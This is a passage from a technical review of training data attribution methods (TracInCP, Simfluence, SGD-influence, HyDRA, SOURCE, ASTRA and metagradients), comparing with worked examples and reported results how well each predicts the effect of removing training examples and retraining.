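This assumes that training visits every example exactly once between checkpoints and that the learning rate $\eta_i$ stays constant from checkpoint $i-1$ to checkpoint $i$. The gradient at the first checkpoint after the visit approximates the gradient at the visit. The one-visit assumption often fails in practice. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the checkpoints were 30 epochs apart, so one gradient approximated the gradients at 30 visits.

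Pruthi and colleagues note that the one-visit assumption matters only if we want the scores to add up, approximately, to the total change in loss. They also give an interpretation that doesn't need it, in which TracInCP estimates the effect that $z$ would have had if training had taken a step on it at each saved checkpoint. This lets us score examples that were never in the training data. It also makes the result less dependent on the order in which a particular run visited the data, so they consider the checkpoint version an improvement on the ideal one in that respect.

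But each of these hypothetical steps is a separate one-step experiment that starts from its own checkpoint. Adding up the results is not the same as forecasting a run that takes all the steps in sequence.

### Finding mislabelled images

The main evidence in the 2020 paper is the CIFAR-10 test with 10% wrong labels, which cut the network's test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%. TracInCP put more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the first 20% of its self-influence ranking. Influence functions and the representer point method, which explains a prediction through the network's last layer, put fewer than 50% there. Correcting the labels TracInCP found also raised test accuracy more than correcting those the other two methods found.

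This is a real advantage, but the experiment doesn't show that it came from combining checkpoints. TracInCP differed from the influence functions both in using nine checkpoints instead of one and in not using curvature. A single checkpoint from before the network memorised the wrong labels might have done nearly as well as all nine.

Weighting all the checkpoints equally gave similar results to weighting them by learning rate, which Pruthi and colleagues take as support for leaving the learning rate out. But the two weightings are very different, because the learning rate fell a thousandfold over the run, and weighting by it gives the first three checkpoints about 90% of the total weight. A test that gives similar results for both is probably not sensitive to how well the weighted sum follows the training process.

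The researchers also used only the network's last layer, for both influence functions and TracInCP, because the Hessian of the whole network was too large. Finding mislabelled data also doesn't test whether a method can predict the effect of removing examples and retraining, because mislabelled images tend to have large gradients and a method can find them without making that prediction.

On MNIST, where the network was small enough to use all the parameters, TracInCP again found more of the wrong labels than the other two methods. The comparison with influence functions is weaker, because their scores came from a randomised estimate of the inverse Hessian that was noisy and sometimes did not converge. Summing over every step, instead of every 30th checkpoint, found the wrong labels only slightly faster.

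More checkpoints brought TracInCP closer to the sum over every step, and checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly helped more than the same number of evenly spaced ones. Pruthi and colleagues therefore recommend saving checkpoints more often while the loss is falling quickly. This is sensible advice for approximating the full sum, but it should improve predictions of retraining only if the full sum itself predicts retraining.

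### The sum on the four-example run

The run with four quadratic losses lets us check this. Its measured output is the parameter $\theta$ itself, so the test gradient is 1 and TracIn just adds up the example's own gradient along the run, times its weight of $1/4$. With infinitely small steps, for a run of length $T$, this gives

$$\frac{1}{4}\Big[(2 - b)\,T - 2\,(1 - e^{-T})\Big],$$

while the true first-order effect of removing the example is

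$$\frac{1}{4}\Big[(2 - b)(1 - e^{-T}) - 2\,T e^{-T}\Big].$$

The table compares the two at the original stopping time, $\ln 2$, and at time 5, when $\theta$ has almost reached the minimum.

| Example removed | TracIn, time $\ln 2$ | True effect, time $\ln 2$ | TracIn, time 5 | True effect, time 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $b = 0$ | +0.097 | +0.077 | +2.00 | +0.480 |
| $b = 1$ | −0.077 | −0.048 | +0.753 | +0.231 |
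| $b = 2$ | −0.250 | −0.173 | −0.497 | −0.017 |
| $b = 5$ | −0.770 | −0.548 | −4.25 | −0.762 |

For the short training run, TracIn gets the signs right but overstates the effects by 25% to 60%. For $b = 5$ it is closer than the influence formula at the same checkpoint, which gave −1.00. For the long run, TracIn's estimates are far too large and would keep growing with more training. At the minimum, the example with $b = 5$ still has a gradient of −3, so it adds −0.75 to the sum per unit of training time, while the true effect settles at −0.75 in total.

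TracIn overestimates influence because it leaves out the factor $I - \eta_t H_t$ in the recursion through the training steps. This factor accounts for the other examples pulling $\theta$ back. The error is clearest for the example with $b = 2$, whose score is about 30 times too large. That example pulled $\theta$ towards 2 early on, but the run would have ended near 2 without it, so removing it changes almost nothing.

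The scores still divide up exactly what happened in the run. The TracIn scores add up to −1 at time $\ln 2$ and to −1.99 at time 5, which is minus the distance $\theta$ had travelled. Pruthi and colleagues write that TracIn explains the change in loss from the start of training to the end, while influence functions imitate dropping an example and retraining. They prefer the first aim because deleting one of several near-identical examples changes little even if the group matters a lot. That is a good reason if we want to explain a prediction, but if we want to know which data we can drop, the small effect of deleting one copy is the correct answer.

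Dividing the sum by the length of the run would stop the growth. For $b = 5$ at time 5, the result would be −0.85, close to the true −0.762, but only because the curvature here is 1. Where the curvature is 0.01, the true effect settles at 100 times the example's gradient, and averaging gradients does not produce that factor. A falling learning rate would also limit the growth, as would fitting every training example, because the gradients then go to zero.

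### Training order

TracIn sums terms from individual steps, so its score doesn't depend on the order of the steps. Schioppa and colleagues show why this is a problem by changing an example's weight at a single step. The TracIn formula then contains only that step's term, although the change also alters every later step of the run.

In a training run of length 5 on four examples, only 0.7% of a parameter change made at the start remains at the end, but TracIn gives that change the same weight as one made in the last moment. For that model, a score computed late in the run is closer to the true effect than the sum over the whole run. Where the curvature is negative, the sum gives early changes too little weight.

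### Simulating the run instead

In *Simfluence*, Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023) object to adding up influence at all. If 100 examples teach the same essential fact, influence functions split the credit between them, so each may rank below a single example that teaches something trivial. The ideal version of TracIn instead gives most of the credit to whichever of the 100 examples came first in training.

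They propose replacing the score with a simulator. Given a list of the examples used at each step, it predicts the loss on a test example throughout the run. Their simulator, Simfluence-Linear, makes the loss after a step a linear function of the loss before it:

$$L_t = \alpha(c_t)\, L_{t-1} + \beta(c_t).$$

Here $c_t$ is the batch at step $t$. Each training example has two learned numbers, one multiplicative and one additive, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their respective sums over the batch. TracIn corresponds to fixing $\alpha$ at 1.

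The multiplicative part can represent both redundancy between examples and the effect of their order. Suppose two examples each halve a loss that starts at 2. The first to appear lowers it by 1 and the second by 0.5. An additive model would give each example the average reduction, 0.75, and would predict that a third such example takes the loss from 0.5 to −0.25, whereas halving gives 0.25. Order matters if one example halves the loss and another lowers it by 0.1. A loss of 1 then falls to 0.4 if the halving comes first and to 0.45 if it comes second.

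Guu and colleagues fitted the simulator to 20 fine-tuning runs and tested it on 10 new ones. In each run, they tuned a small subset of the 3 billion parameters of T0, a language model, on 64 examples drawn from a pool of 100. The table shows the rank correlation between the predicted and actual final losses of the test examples for two tasks: choosing the more plausible next sentence (COPA) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE).

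| Method | COPA | RTE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TracInCP, 10 checkpoints | 0.448 | 0.040 |
| TracInCP, every step of 20 runs | 0.469 | 0.034 |
| Additive simulator fitted to measured losses | 0.786 | 0.543 |
| Simfluence-Linear | 0.886 | 0.887 |

Using every step of 20 runs (about 1,300 states of the network) instead of 10 checkpoints made almost no difference. So in this experiment, TracInCP's errors did not come from having too few checkpoints or from the randomness of one run.

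The additive simulator differs from TracInCP over all steps only in using measured loss changes instead of gradient products, and this accounts for a gain of 0.32 on COPA and 0.51 on RTE. Allowing multiplicative effects added another 0.10 and 0.34. Guu and colleagues point out that language models usually train with optimisers such as Adam, whose steps differ a lot in size from the plain gradient steps that TracInCP assumes. The close agreement for single steps on the MNIST network did not carry over to these language models.

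These correlations are computed across test examples, and the simulator starts from each test example's known initial loss, so they don't directly measure how well a method ranks the training data. The simulator was also less accurate when Guu and colleagues tuned all of a model's parameters, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.81.

The simulator also needs many runs. Schioppa and colleagues call the approach computationally expensive because every test example needs its own simulator. Each simulator has two parameters per training example, and Guu and colleagues found 20 to 60 training steps per training example more than sufficient. The simulator can't simulate examples that were missing from the earlier runs, or represent the effect of two facts that are useful only together, such as "Paris is in France" and "France is in Europe".

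### When the signs differ between checkpoints

A sum over checkpoints can also hide influence that changes sign. In the simplified version of Lee and colleagues' toy network, extra weight on the dog first lowered the sparrow's loss by 0.034 and later raised it by 0.026. If TracInCP used one checkpoint from each period, with equal learning rates, the total would be 0.008. The dog would look almost irrelevant to the sparrow, even though it mattered in both periods. With a second checkpoint from the early period, it would look clearly helpful.

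The small total is correct for the final model if both effects last to the end of training, because they then cancel. But if the network would have learned the early lesson anyway, only the later harm remains, and the sum understates it. Lee and colleagues want to attribute a behaviour to particular data in a particular period of training, which requires keeping the scores separate. This takes no extra computation, since TracInCP already calculates the score at each checkpoint.

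### Averaging over independent runs

Averaging over training runs with different random seeds reduces the noise in a score without changing its definition. Averaging over checkpoints from a single run reduces the noise less, because the checkpoints share an initialisation and a batch order. If the noise in the scores from six checkpoints has a pairwise correlation of 0.8, averaging them removes only 17% of the noise variance, whereas averaging six independent runs removes 83%. Checkpoint averaging also changes what we are estimating, because the expected score changes during training.

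Vary and colleagues give a formula for how much averaging over runs helps. They split a method's prediction into its average over all possible runs and a random error, and write $c$ for the variance of the error divided by the variance of the average prediction. With $E$ independent runs, the correlation with retraining is approximately

$$\rho_E \approx \frac{\rho_\infty}{\sqrt{1 + c/E}},$$

where $\rho_\infty$ is the correlation that infinitely many runs would give. Averaging can't exceed $\rho_\infty$. Whatever is systematically wrong with the scores, including their error at unconverged checkpoints, stays in it.

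In K and Søgaard's small MNIST networks, scores from two different initialisations had a correlation of 0.78 for TracInCP and 0.02 for the influence formula. If the errors are independent, the correlation between two runs is $1/(1+c)$, so $c$ is about 0.28 for TracInCP and 49 for the influence formula. With these values, the averaging formula above predicts that one run would reach 88% of the ceiling for TracInCP but only 14% for the influence formula, and that 30 runs would reach only 62% for the influence formula. The ceilings may also differ between the methods. TracInCP could be more stable because it uses several checkpoints or because it doesn't use the Hessian, and this comparison does not separate the two effects.

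Vary and colleagues ran much larger experiments. They trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, a BERT model on a question-answering dataset (QNLI) and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text (WikiText-2). For each, they retrained on 300 or 400 random halves of the data with 20 or 40 seeds per half, for at least 8,000 runs per dataset. They then compared the results with scores averaged over up to 30 other runs.

| Method | Checkpoints used in each run | Runs averaged |
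| --- | --- | --- |
| EK-FAC | Final checkpoint only | 30 on CIFAR-10, 20 on QNLI, 10 on WikiText-2 |
| TracInCP | 5 on QNLI, 6 on WikiText-2 | 20 on QNLI, 10 on WikiText-2 |

EK-FAC is the influence formula with the curvature matrix factored into smaller matrices that are easy to invert. It used only the final checkpoint, so all of its gain comes from averaging over runs. TracInCP combined checkpoints within each run before averaging over runs. The experiments didn't include TracInCP with a single checkpoint per run or EK-FAC with several, so we can't tell what the extra checkpoints contributed.

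The gain from averaging over more training runs is predictable. Scores from two runs were enough to forecast the LDS of larger averages to within 0.008 on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, and to within 0.005 on WikiText-2. Only the single-model version of TRAK on CIFAR-10 needed more, at five runs. A researcher can therefore train twice and estimate whether more runs are worthwhile. For GPT-2, ten runs of EK-FAC gave an LDS of 0.464, almost the same as the 0.468 from earlier work on the same setup.

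The formula assumes independent errors, so it can't predict the benefit of adding checkpoints from the same run. Vary and colleagues treat the choice of checkpoint as random error, which works if the choice among several late checkpoints is arbitrary. But scores also change systematically as the network learns, so averaging over randomly chosen checkpoints would give the average score over training. The four-example run shows that this average can be far from the effect of removing an example.

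### Other kinds of ensemble

Park and colleagues average TRAK over models trained on different random subsets of the data and report that this improves its scores significantly. They average partly to reduce noise and partly to bring the scores closer to what the LDS measures. A score from one model describes an example's effect given one particular training set, while the LDS measures its effect across many subsets. Each model contributes only to the scores of the examples in its own subset.

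*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), which examines whether data influences small and large models in the same way, also averages over separately trained models. It leaves out a term that TRAK multiplies its scores by, which depends on how far the model's probability for the correct answer is from 1. After long training, a model can be so confident that this distance rounds to exactly zero, which makes the scores zero too. Leaving the term out did not make the predictions worse and in many cases improved them. Averaging more models would not have helped much if all of them were that confident.

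Averaging over groups of training examples can make scores a little more stable. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studied tabular models pre-trained on synthetic tasks and compared task rankings across seeds and checkpoints. Stability was 0.85 for influence scores, 0.80 for TracIn and 0.78 for TRAK. Summing the scores of tasks generated by the same mechanism raised these to 0.91, 0.84 and 0.84. According to the paper, influence and TracIn can each be reproducible and still disagree about which tasks matter, because they define influence differently. More runs would make each method's scores more precise but would not make the two methods agree.

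Combining attribution methods doesn't reliably improve the ranking. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) compared the top-ranked training images from eight methods on a collection of artworks. Most pairs of methods shared less than 35% of their top images, which suggested that a combined ranking could be better than any single one. The combined ranking gave mixed results that depended on the dataset. If one method ranks an image correctly and another doesn't, averaging gives a rank between the two.

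In *MathaMAGICal*, gradient dot products from a single checkpoint had almost no correlation with the results of retraining, even over windows of only 100 steps, whereas exact derivatives through the same steps predicted those results well. The comparison did not include TracIn, so it is unclear how much a plain sum of dot products over the window would have narrowed the gap.

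## Can influence be traced through training from a few checkpoints?

TracInCP leaves out how each training step changes the effect of earlier steps. Unrolled differentiation includes this by differentiating the final parameters through every training step, from first to last. The change at each step appears as the factor $I - \eta_t H_t$. The method does not assume that any gradient is zero, so it works wherever the run stopped. The result also reflects the learning rates, the number of steps and when an example appeared.

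The problem is storage, because the recursion needs the gradients and curvature at every step, and therefore the parameters too. One saved state of a model with 120 million parameters takes about 0.5 GB, so saving all 10,000 steps of a run would take about 4.8 TB. Six checkpoints would take about 3 GB.

### Tracing every step

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, defined the SGD-influence of an example as the difference between two runs of stochastic gradient descent. Both runs start from the same parameters and use the same batches, but one leaves out the example's gradient whenever that example appears in a batch. The definition applies at every step of training, whether or not the model has reached a minimum.

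To estimate it without retraining, they save the parameters, the batch and the learning rate at every step, then work backwards. The calculation starts from the test gradient at the final parameters, $u_T$, and updates it for each earlier step:

$$u_t = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, u_{t+1}.$$

The vector $u_{t+1}$ gives the effect on the final test loss of a small parameter change made just after step $t$. Removing $z$ therefore changes the test loss by about

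$$\sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{B}\; u_{t+1}^\top \nabla L(z, \theta_t).$$

One backward pass gives the scores of all training examples for one test loss. The pass multiplies the Hessian by vectors without building it, and each product takes about as long as a few gradient computations.

Hara and colleagues tested the estimate on problems with 200 training examples, where they could rerun training without each example in turn. The network had two layers of eight units. The table shows Kendall's tau between the estimated and actual effects.

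| Dataset | Logistic regression, SGD-influence | Logistic regression, influence formula | Network, SGD-influence | Network, influence formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census data (Adult) | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The test favours SGD-influence because the actual effects came from runs with the same initialisation and batch order as the run it traced. The influence formula was also at a disadvantage on the networks. Hara and colleagues added 1.0 to the Hessian's diagonal to deal with negative eigenvalues, which can be enough damping to make the score close to a plain gradient product. Even the full trace reached only 0.45 on two of the networks. Part of the remaining error probably comes from the first-order approximation, since removing one example out of 200 is a fairly large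 change.

For larger networks, they traced only the last of 20 epochs, so they needed saved states only from that epoch. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, removing the images that this shorter trace picked out improved accuracy about as much as removing those picked out by the full trace. In the main test, however, retraining left the images out only in the last epoch, so tracing that epoch alone could miss little of the effect. For the four-example model trained for a time of 5, the last fifth of the run accounts for 63% of the effect of removing $b = 5$. In a direction with much lower curvature, it would account for only about a fifth. Tracing only the last epoch also can't estimate the influence of data that the model saw only earlier.

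### Leaving out the curvature

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *HYDRA*, avoided the Hessian products by setting the Hessian of the data loss to zero. Their method works forwards, updating a derivative $\delta$ for each training example as training proceeds. With weight decay of strength $\omega$, the recursion shrinks to

$$\delta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta_t \omega)\,\delta_t + \eta_t g_t.$$

In one experiment, this was 971 times faster than keeping the Hessian. But tracing all the training examples at once requires storing a vector as large as the model for each example.

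Without weight decay, only the sum of the pushes $\eta_t g_t$ remains. This is TracIn's sum, except that the test gradient is taken at the final parameters instead of at each step. In the four-example run, the test gradient is always 1, so HyDRA gives the same scores as TracIn.

Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the error from dropping the Hessian, but it is too loose to be useful. For a constant learning rate, the bound is $LM/\omega$, where $L$ is an upper limit on the curvature and $M$ on the size of the true derivative. With $L = 0.5$ and $\omega = 0.001$, the bound is $500M$, whereas estimating zero for every example gives an error of at most $M$. The proof also assumes that training converges, although the method does not require convergence.

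They also state that the error vanishes over time if the learning rate decays exponentially, but this appears not to hold in general. Exponentially decaying learning rates add up to a finite total, so training in effect covers only a limited distance. With one parameter and constant curvature, for example, the error that builds up early never fully decays.

### Splitting the run into segments

SOURCE, a 2024 method by Bae and colleagues, keeps the curvature without saving every step. It splits training into a few segments and summarises each one using a few checkpoints. It estimates the average effect over random batch orders instead of the effect in one particular run. On average, an example has weight $1/N$ in each step.

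Each segment $\ell$ has two summaries. The matrix $R_\ell$ is the product of the factors $I - \eta_t H_t$ over the segment's steps, and it gives what remains at the end of the segment of a parameter change made before it began. The vector $a_\ell$ is the change that the segment itself adds, which is the combined effect of all its pushes $\eta_t g_t / N$ by the end of the segment. With three segments, removing the example changes the final parameters by

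$$a_3 + R_3\, a_2 + R_3 R_2\, a_1.$$

This only regroups the terms of the recursion, so it is still exact for any one run. The approximations come next. SOURCE treats the segments as statistically independent, so it can average each $R_\ell$ and $a_\ell$ separately. Within a segment, it treats the gradient and the curvature as stationary, meaning that their averages $\bar g$ and $\bar H$ stay the same throughout, and it replaces the learning rate with its mean $\bar\eta$. It also treats different steps as independent. After $K$ steps, the averages are

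$$\bar R = (I - \bar\eta \bar H)^K \approx \exp(-\bar\eta K \bar H),$$

$$\bar a = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=0}^{K-1} \bar\eta\, (I - \bar\eta \bar H)^j\, \bar g \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\big(I - \exp(-\bar\eta K \bar H)\big)\bar H^{-1} \bar g.$$

The second result is the sum of a geometric series. The matrix exponential acts on each eigenvalue separately, so we can look at one eigenvector direction at a time. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, a fraction $\exp(-\eta K\sigma)$ of any earlier change remains after the segment. The segment multiplies the example's average gradient by $(1 - \exp(-\eta K\sigma))/\sigma$, apart from the factor $1/N$.

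This is nearly the factor that the recursion gave for constant gradient and curvature. It is close to $1/\sigma$ where the curvature is high, as in the influence formula, and to $\eta K$, the sum of the learning rates, where the curvature is low, as in a plain sum of gradients.

### Why stopping early works like damping

If the whole run is a single segment, nothing comes before it, and the estimate is just $\bar a$. Bae and colleagues point out that the factor $(1 - \exp(-\eta K \sigma))/\sigma$ behaves much like $1/(\sigma + \lambda)$, the factor in the damped influence formula, with damping constant $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$. The table compares the two factors for a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, so $\lambda = 0.1$.

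| Curvature $\sigma$ | Share of an earlier change that survives | SOURCE factor for one segment | Damped influence factor, $1/(\sigma + 0.1)$ | Undamped factor, $1/\sigma$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | undefined |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 9.52 | 9.09 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 6.32 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 10 | about 0 | 0.10 | 0.099 | 0.1 |

The damped factor is always the smaller of the two when the curvature is positive, but never by more than about 23%. The undamped formula is far off in directions with low curvature. At a curvature of 0.01 it gives 100, because it assumes that the parameters reach the new minimum, while 100 steps take them only about a tenth of the way.

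In this derivation, the damping constant is inversely proportional to the amount of training, so a run that is twice as long has half the damping and an infinitely long run has none. An influence formula with the right damping therefore accounts for early stopping, at least if the gradient and curvature change little during the run. Researchers usually treat damping as a numerical trick for inverting a matrix and choose the constant by hand.

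The same rule gives a damping constant for forecasts over a limited number of further steps, for which Wei and colleagues suggested intermediate damping. For a forecast 10 steps ahead at a learning rate of 0.1, the rule gives $\lambda = 1$. In a direction with curvature 0.5, the damped factor is 0.67, compared with 0.80 from the recursion and 2 from the undamped formula.

The damping also depends on the optimiser. With momentum of strength $\beta$, which carries over part of each step into the next, SOURCE divides the learning rate by $1 - \beta$. For Adam and similar optimisers, it multiplies the damping constant by the inverse of the optimiser's rescaling matrix. Parameters that take larger steps get less damping because they can move further during training.

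### SOURCE on the four-example run

The run that stops at time $\ln 2$ has curvature 1 and learning rates that sum to $\ln 2$, so the factor for a single segment is 0.5. The gradient of the example with $b = 5$ goes from $-5$ to $-4$ and averages $-4.44$. Removing the example should therefore change $\theta$ by $0.5 \times (-4.44)/4 = -0.555$. The true first-order effect is $-0.548$, while the influence formula at the checkpoint gave $-1.00$ and TracIn gave $-0.770$.

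Using the final gradient, $-4$, instead of the average gives $-0.5$. Adding the damping constant $1/\ln 2 \approx 1.44$ to the ordinary influence formula gives $-0.41$, which is much better than $-1.00$ but worse than SOURCE.

The average gradient matters more for the example with $b = 1$, whose final gradient is zero. SOURCE with the average gradient gives $-0.055$, against a true effect of $-0.048$. SOURCE's error is $-0.007$ for all four examples because it comes entirely from averaging over the model's path, which is the same for each.

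A longer run shows why more than one segment can be necessary. The table gives the effect of removing each example when training stops at time 5. The two segments have equal lengths.

| Example removed | True effect | Influence formula at the last checkpoint | SOURCE, one segment | SOURCE, two segments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $b = 0$ | +0.480 | +0.497 | +0.398 | +0.469 |
| $b = 1$ | +0.231 | +0.247 | +0.150 | +0.221 |
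| $b = 2$ | −0.017 | −0.003 | −0.099 | −0.028 |
| $b = 5$ | −0.762 | −0.753 | −0.844 | −0.773 |

Using one segment gives too much weight to gradients from the start of the run, which have lost most of their effect by the end. With two segments, only 8% of the first segment's effect survives to the end, and the error falls from 0.082 to 0.011. The ordinary influence formula does about as well, because the model has almost converged by time 5.

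### What SOURCE needs and what it costs

Bae and colleagues saved six checkpoints per run and grouped them into early, middle and late segments of training. They averaged the gradients and the curvature over the checkpoints in each segment. They used EK-FAC for the curvature, the same factored matrix as in their influence-function baseline, which makes it easy to apply the exponential to each eigenvalue.

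Scoring the whole training set takes about six times as much computation as EK-FAC influence functions at the final checkpoint, because each checkpoint needs its own curvature estimate and pass over the training gradients. A faster version first averages the parameters within each segment, which reduces the computation to about three times that of EK-FAC influence functions. Neither version requires a record of which step used which example.

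Users need the saved checkpoints, the learning rates, the number of steps and the optimiser's rescaling matrix. These are often missing for models that other people trained, in which case Bae and colleagues suggest influence functions or TRAK.

### Results on networks trained for longer

The main experiments covered regression, image classification, text classification and language modelling, with networks of 560,000 to 120 million parameters. SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task when each method used one training run. When the methods averaged scores over ten runs, SOURCE still had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9.

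For a small network trained for 20 epochs on about 6,000 images of clothing (FashionMNIST), Bae and colleagues compared more methods.

| Method | LDS, one run | LDS, ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| HyDRA, without the Hessian | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracInCP, 6 checkpoints | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC), last checkpoint | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
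| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

HyDRA used every step of training but did worse than TracInCP with six checkpoints, so for this network accurate curvature mattered more than having every state of the run. Averaging over ten runs hardly improved HyDRA or TracInCP, which suggests that their errors are mostly systematic rather than random. Averaging helped influence functions a lot, and with ten runs they matched a single run of SOURCE.

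Retraining alone did not produce good scores either. Bae and colleagues trained 512 models on random halves of the data and, for each example, took the difference between the average output of the models trained with it and those trained without it. That gave an LDS of 0.11, because 512 runs are too few to separate the small effects of single examples from the noise.

They also removed the most influential training examples for each of 100 correctly classified test examples and retrained to see whether the prediction changed. Removing the examples that SOURCE picked changed more predictions than removing those picked by the other methods, including on CIFAR-10. Its advantage was larger for networks that had trained only briefly or in two stages.

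### Networks that had not converged

To test non-convergence directly, Bae and colleagues randomized 30% of the labels or target values in two datasets, FashionMNIST and a dataset of concrete strengths. They trained for only three epochs to avoid fitting the noise, and used the checkpoint from the end of each epoch. Influence functions now did worse than TracInCP on both datasets, and SOURCE did best. A single run of SOURCE typically beat even ten-run averages of the other methods.

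The baseline's damping makes this result harder to interpret. Bae and colleagues used a damping constant of $10^{-8}$ for influence functions, to be consistent with TRAK, but their formula implies a much larger value for the FashionMNIST network. Three epochs of about 6,000 images in batches of 64 make about 280 steps, and the learning rate of 0.01 with momentum of 0.9 acts like a rate of 0.1. The product is 28, so the damping constant should be about 1/28, or 0.036.

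In a direction with curvature 0.001, the influence functions would therefore multiply the gradient by 1,000, while a run of that length could multiply it by only about 28. So the experiment shows that an almost undamped influence formula fails on an unconverged network, but not how much SOURCE would improve on a formula with suitable damping.

An experiment on linear models gives cleaner evidence that stopping early is the cause. Bae and colleagues trained a linear regression and a logistic regression for three epochs and applied SOURCE with a single segment. Both losses are convex, so retraining can't lead to a different minimum. SOURCE again had a higher LDS than influence functions, and the gap narrowed as they trained for more epochs. When they solved for the exact minimum, influence functions predicted the results of retraining well, even for the removal of a single example. But SOURCE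 with one segment is close to a damped influence formula with averaged gradients, so much of its advantage here probably comes from the damping.

### Networks trained in two stages

Segments are most useful when training has distinct stages with different data. Suppose a network trains first on a dataset of $N_1$ examples and then on another. For an example in the first dataset, SOURCE estimates its effect on the final parameters as $\bar R_2\, \bar a_1$, where $\bar a_1$ uses the weight $1/N_1$. Multiplying by $\bar R_2$ removes the part of the effect that the second stage erased.

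The ordinary influence formula does not account for training on one dataset and then another. Pooling the two datasets assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both, but a network usually gets worse at the first task while it learns the second.

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE and other methods on two image collections, using networks trained in two stages. They trained a small network on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, and then on digits rotated by 30 degrees. They trained a ResNet-50 on cartoons, photographs and sketches, and then on art paintings. Each method was used to predict how removing first-stage images would affect the final network's output on test images from the second stage. SOURCE did well compared with the other methods on both collections.

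Influence functions and TRAK had to treat the two datasets as one in this test. The comparison didn't include influence scores computed at the end of the first stage, which would have been a stronger baseline. That baseline would have shown whether the improvement came from modelling the second stage or only from keeping the two datasets apart.

### Where the approximations can fail

The assumption that steps are independent can fail because the parameters at one step are close to those at the next. Suppose that half of all runs spend a segment in a region where the curvature in some direction is 0, and the other half spend it where the curvature is 1. If the learning rates add up to 10, an earlier change in that direction survives fully in the first group and almost disappears in the second, so the average survival is about 50%. SOURCE uses the average curvature, 0.5, and estimates that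 $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, survives.

SOURCE also leaves out negative curvature, because it uses EK-FAC to approximate the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues. Bae and colleagues prefer this matrix partly because negative eigenvalues would make the exponential numerically unstable. Without negative curvature, however, SOURCE can only keep an earlier change the same size or shrink it, so it misses the kind of divergence between runs that made Schioppa and colleagues doubt long forecasts.

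Dividing the run into three equal segments is another simplification, because the gradients and curvature may change quickly in one segment and hardly at all in another. Bae and colleagues warn that both can change drastically while a large transformer is pre-training. They suggest using more segments, which takes more computation, or automatically placing the boundaries where the gradients or curvature change, which they leave to future work. The largest model they tested was a GPT-2 that they fine-tuned, so their experiments don't show how well three segments work for a full pre-training run.

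Averaging over batch orders can also hide a large difference between early and late examples when a model sees each example only once. In a direction where $\eta K \sigma = 5$, an example seen at the start of the segment keeps 0.7% of its effect, while one seen at the end keeps all of it. SOURCE estimates about 20% for both. Shorter segments would reduce this error.

### Better curvature and better scores

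Some of the remaining error comes from EK-FAC itself. It assumes that different layers don't interact and that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs, with further assumptions for convolutional layers. More computation doesn't remove these errors. An older approach uses the Neumann series, which finds the product of the inverse curvature matrix and a vector $v$ by repeating

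$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha\,(G + \lambda I)\,x_k + \alpha v.$$

Iterative methods approach the exact answer, but they can take thousands of iterations. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (July 2025) introduces ASTRA, an iterative method that starts from the EK-FAC answer. It uses the EK-FAC matrix to rescale each later step, so that directions of low curvature converge faster. ASTRA usually needed fewer than 200 iterations per test example.

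With the same damping, ASTRA gave a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every setting, for both influence functions and SOURCE. The settings included the FashionMNIST network trained for three epochs on partly random labels. Influence functions with ASTRA reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and often about 0.6 after averaging over several runs. The gain was especially large for the ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where the LDS after averaging rose from 0.25 to 0.6. This was the only task on which SOURCE did not come first in the 2024 comparison of ten-run averages.

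In these experiments, unlike in 2024, the influence functions used the damping constant that SOURCE implies. They had strong predictive power even where the assumptions of their derivation may not hold. Some of the error attributed to non-convergence may therefore have come from inaccurate curvature or unsuitable damping. The paper isolates the effect of the better solver because both versions used the same damping, but it doesn't separately compare this damping with the nearly undamped formula.

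Stopping the Neumann series early also acts like damping, because each iteration is a step of gradient descent on a quadratic. Stopping after $J$ iterations has roughly the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping constant. For the FashionMNIST network that trained for 20 epochs, SOURCE with one segment implies a damping constant of about 0.002. A solver with $\alpha = 0.1$ that stops after 200 iterations adds 0.05, so its scores would correspond to a training run about 30 times shorter than the real one.

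Experiments on MNIST and FashionMNIST projected the solutions onto directions with different amounts of curvature. Keeping only the high-curvature directions lowered the linear datamodeling score (LDS) a lot, and the LDS kept rising as the solver made progress in the low-curvature directions. The damping constant also affects influence scores most in the low-curvature directions, because a short training run moves the parameters only a small part of the way to the minimum there.

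## Do exact derivatives of a training run predict retraining?

Approximate methods do not predict retraining perfectly, even with accurate curvature. The remaining error could come from the approximations, or a first-order forecast might fail even with the correct derivative. Metagradients can separate these explanations because they are exact derivatives of a training run's outcome with respect to its inputs. For attribution, the inputs are the weights of the training examples, and the predicted change in the outcome from removing a set of examples is minus the sum of their derivatives.

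### Replaying a run backwards

The calculation uses the same backward recursion as SGD-influence, but it covers the optimiser's full state and doesn't approximate the Hessian. For Adam, the state consists of the parameters and the running averages of each gradient and its square. Working from the last step to the first, standard automatic-differentiation software updates the sensitivity of the final loss to the current state and records how much the weights of that step's examples contributed to the loss.

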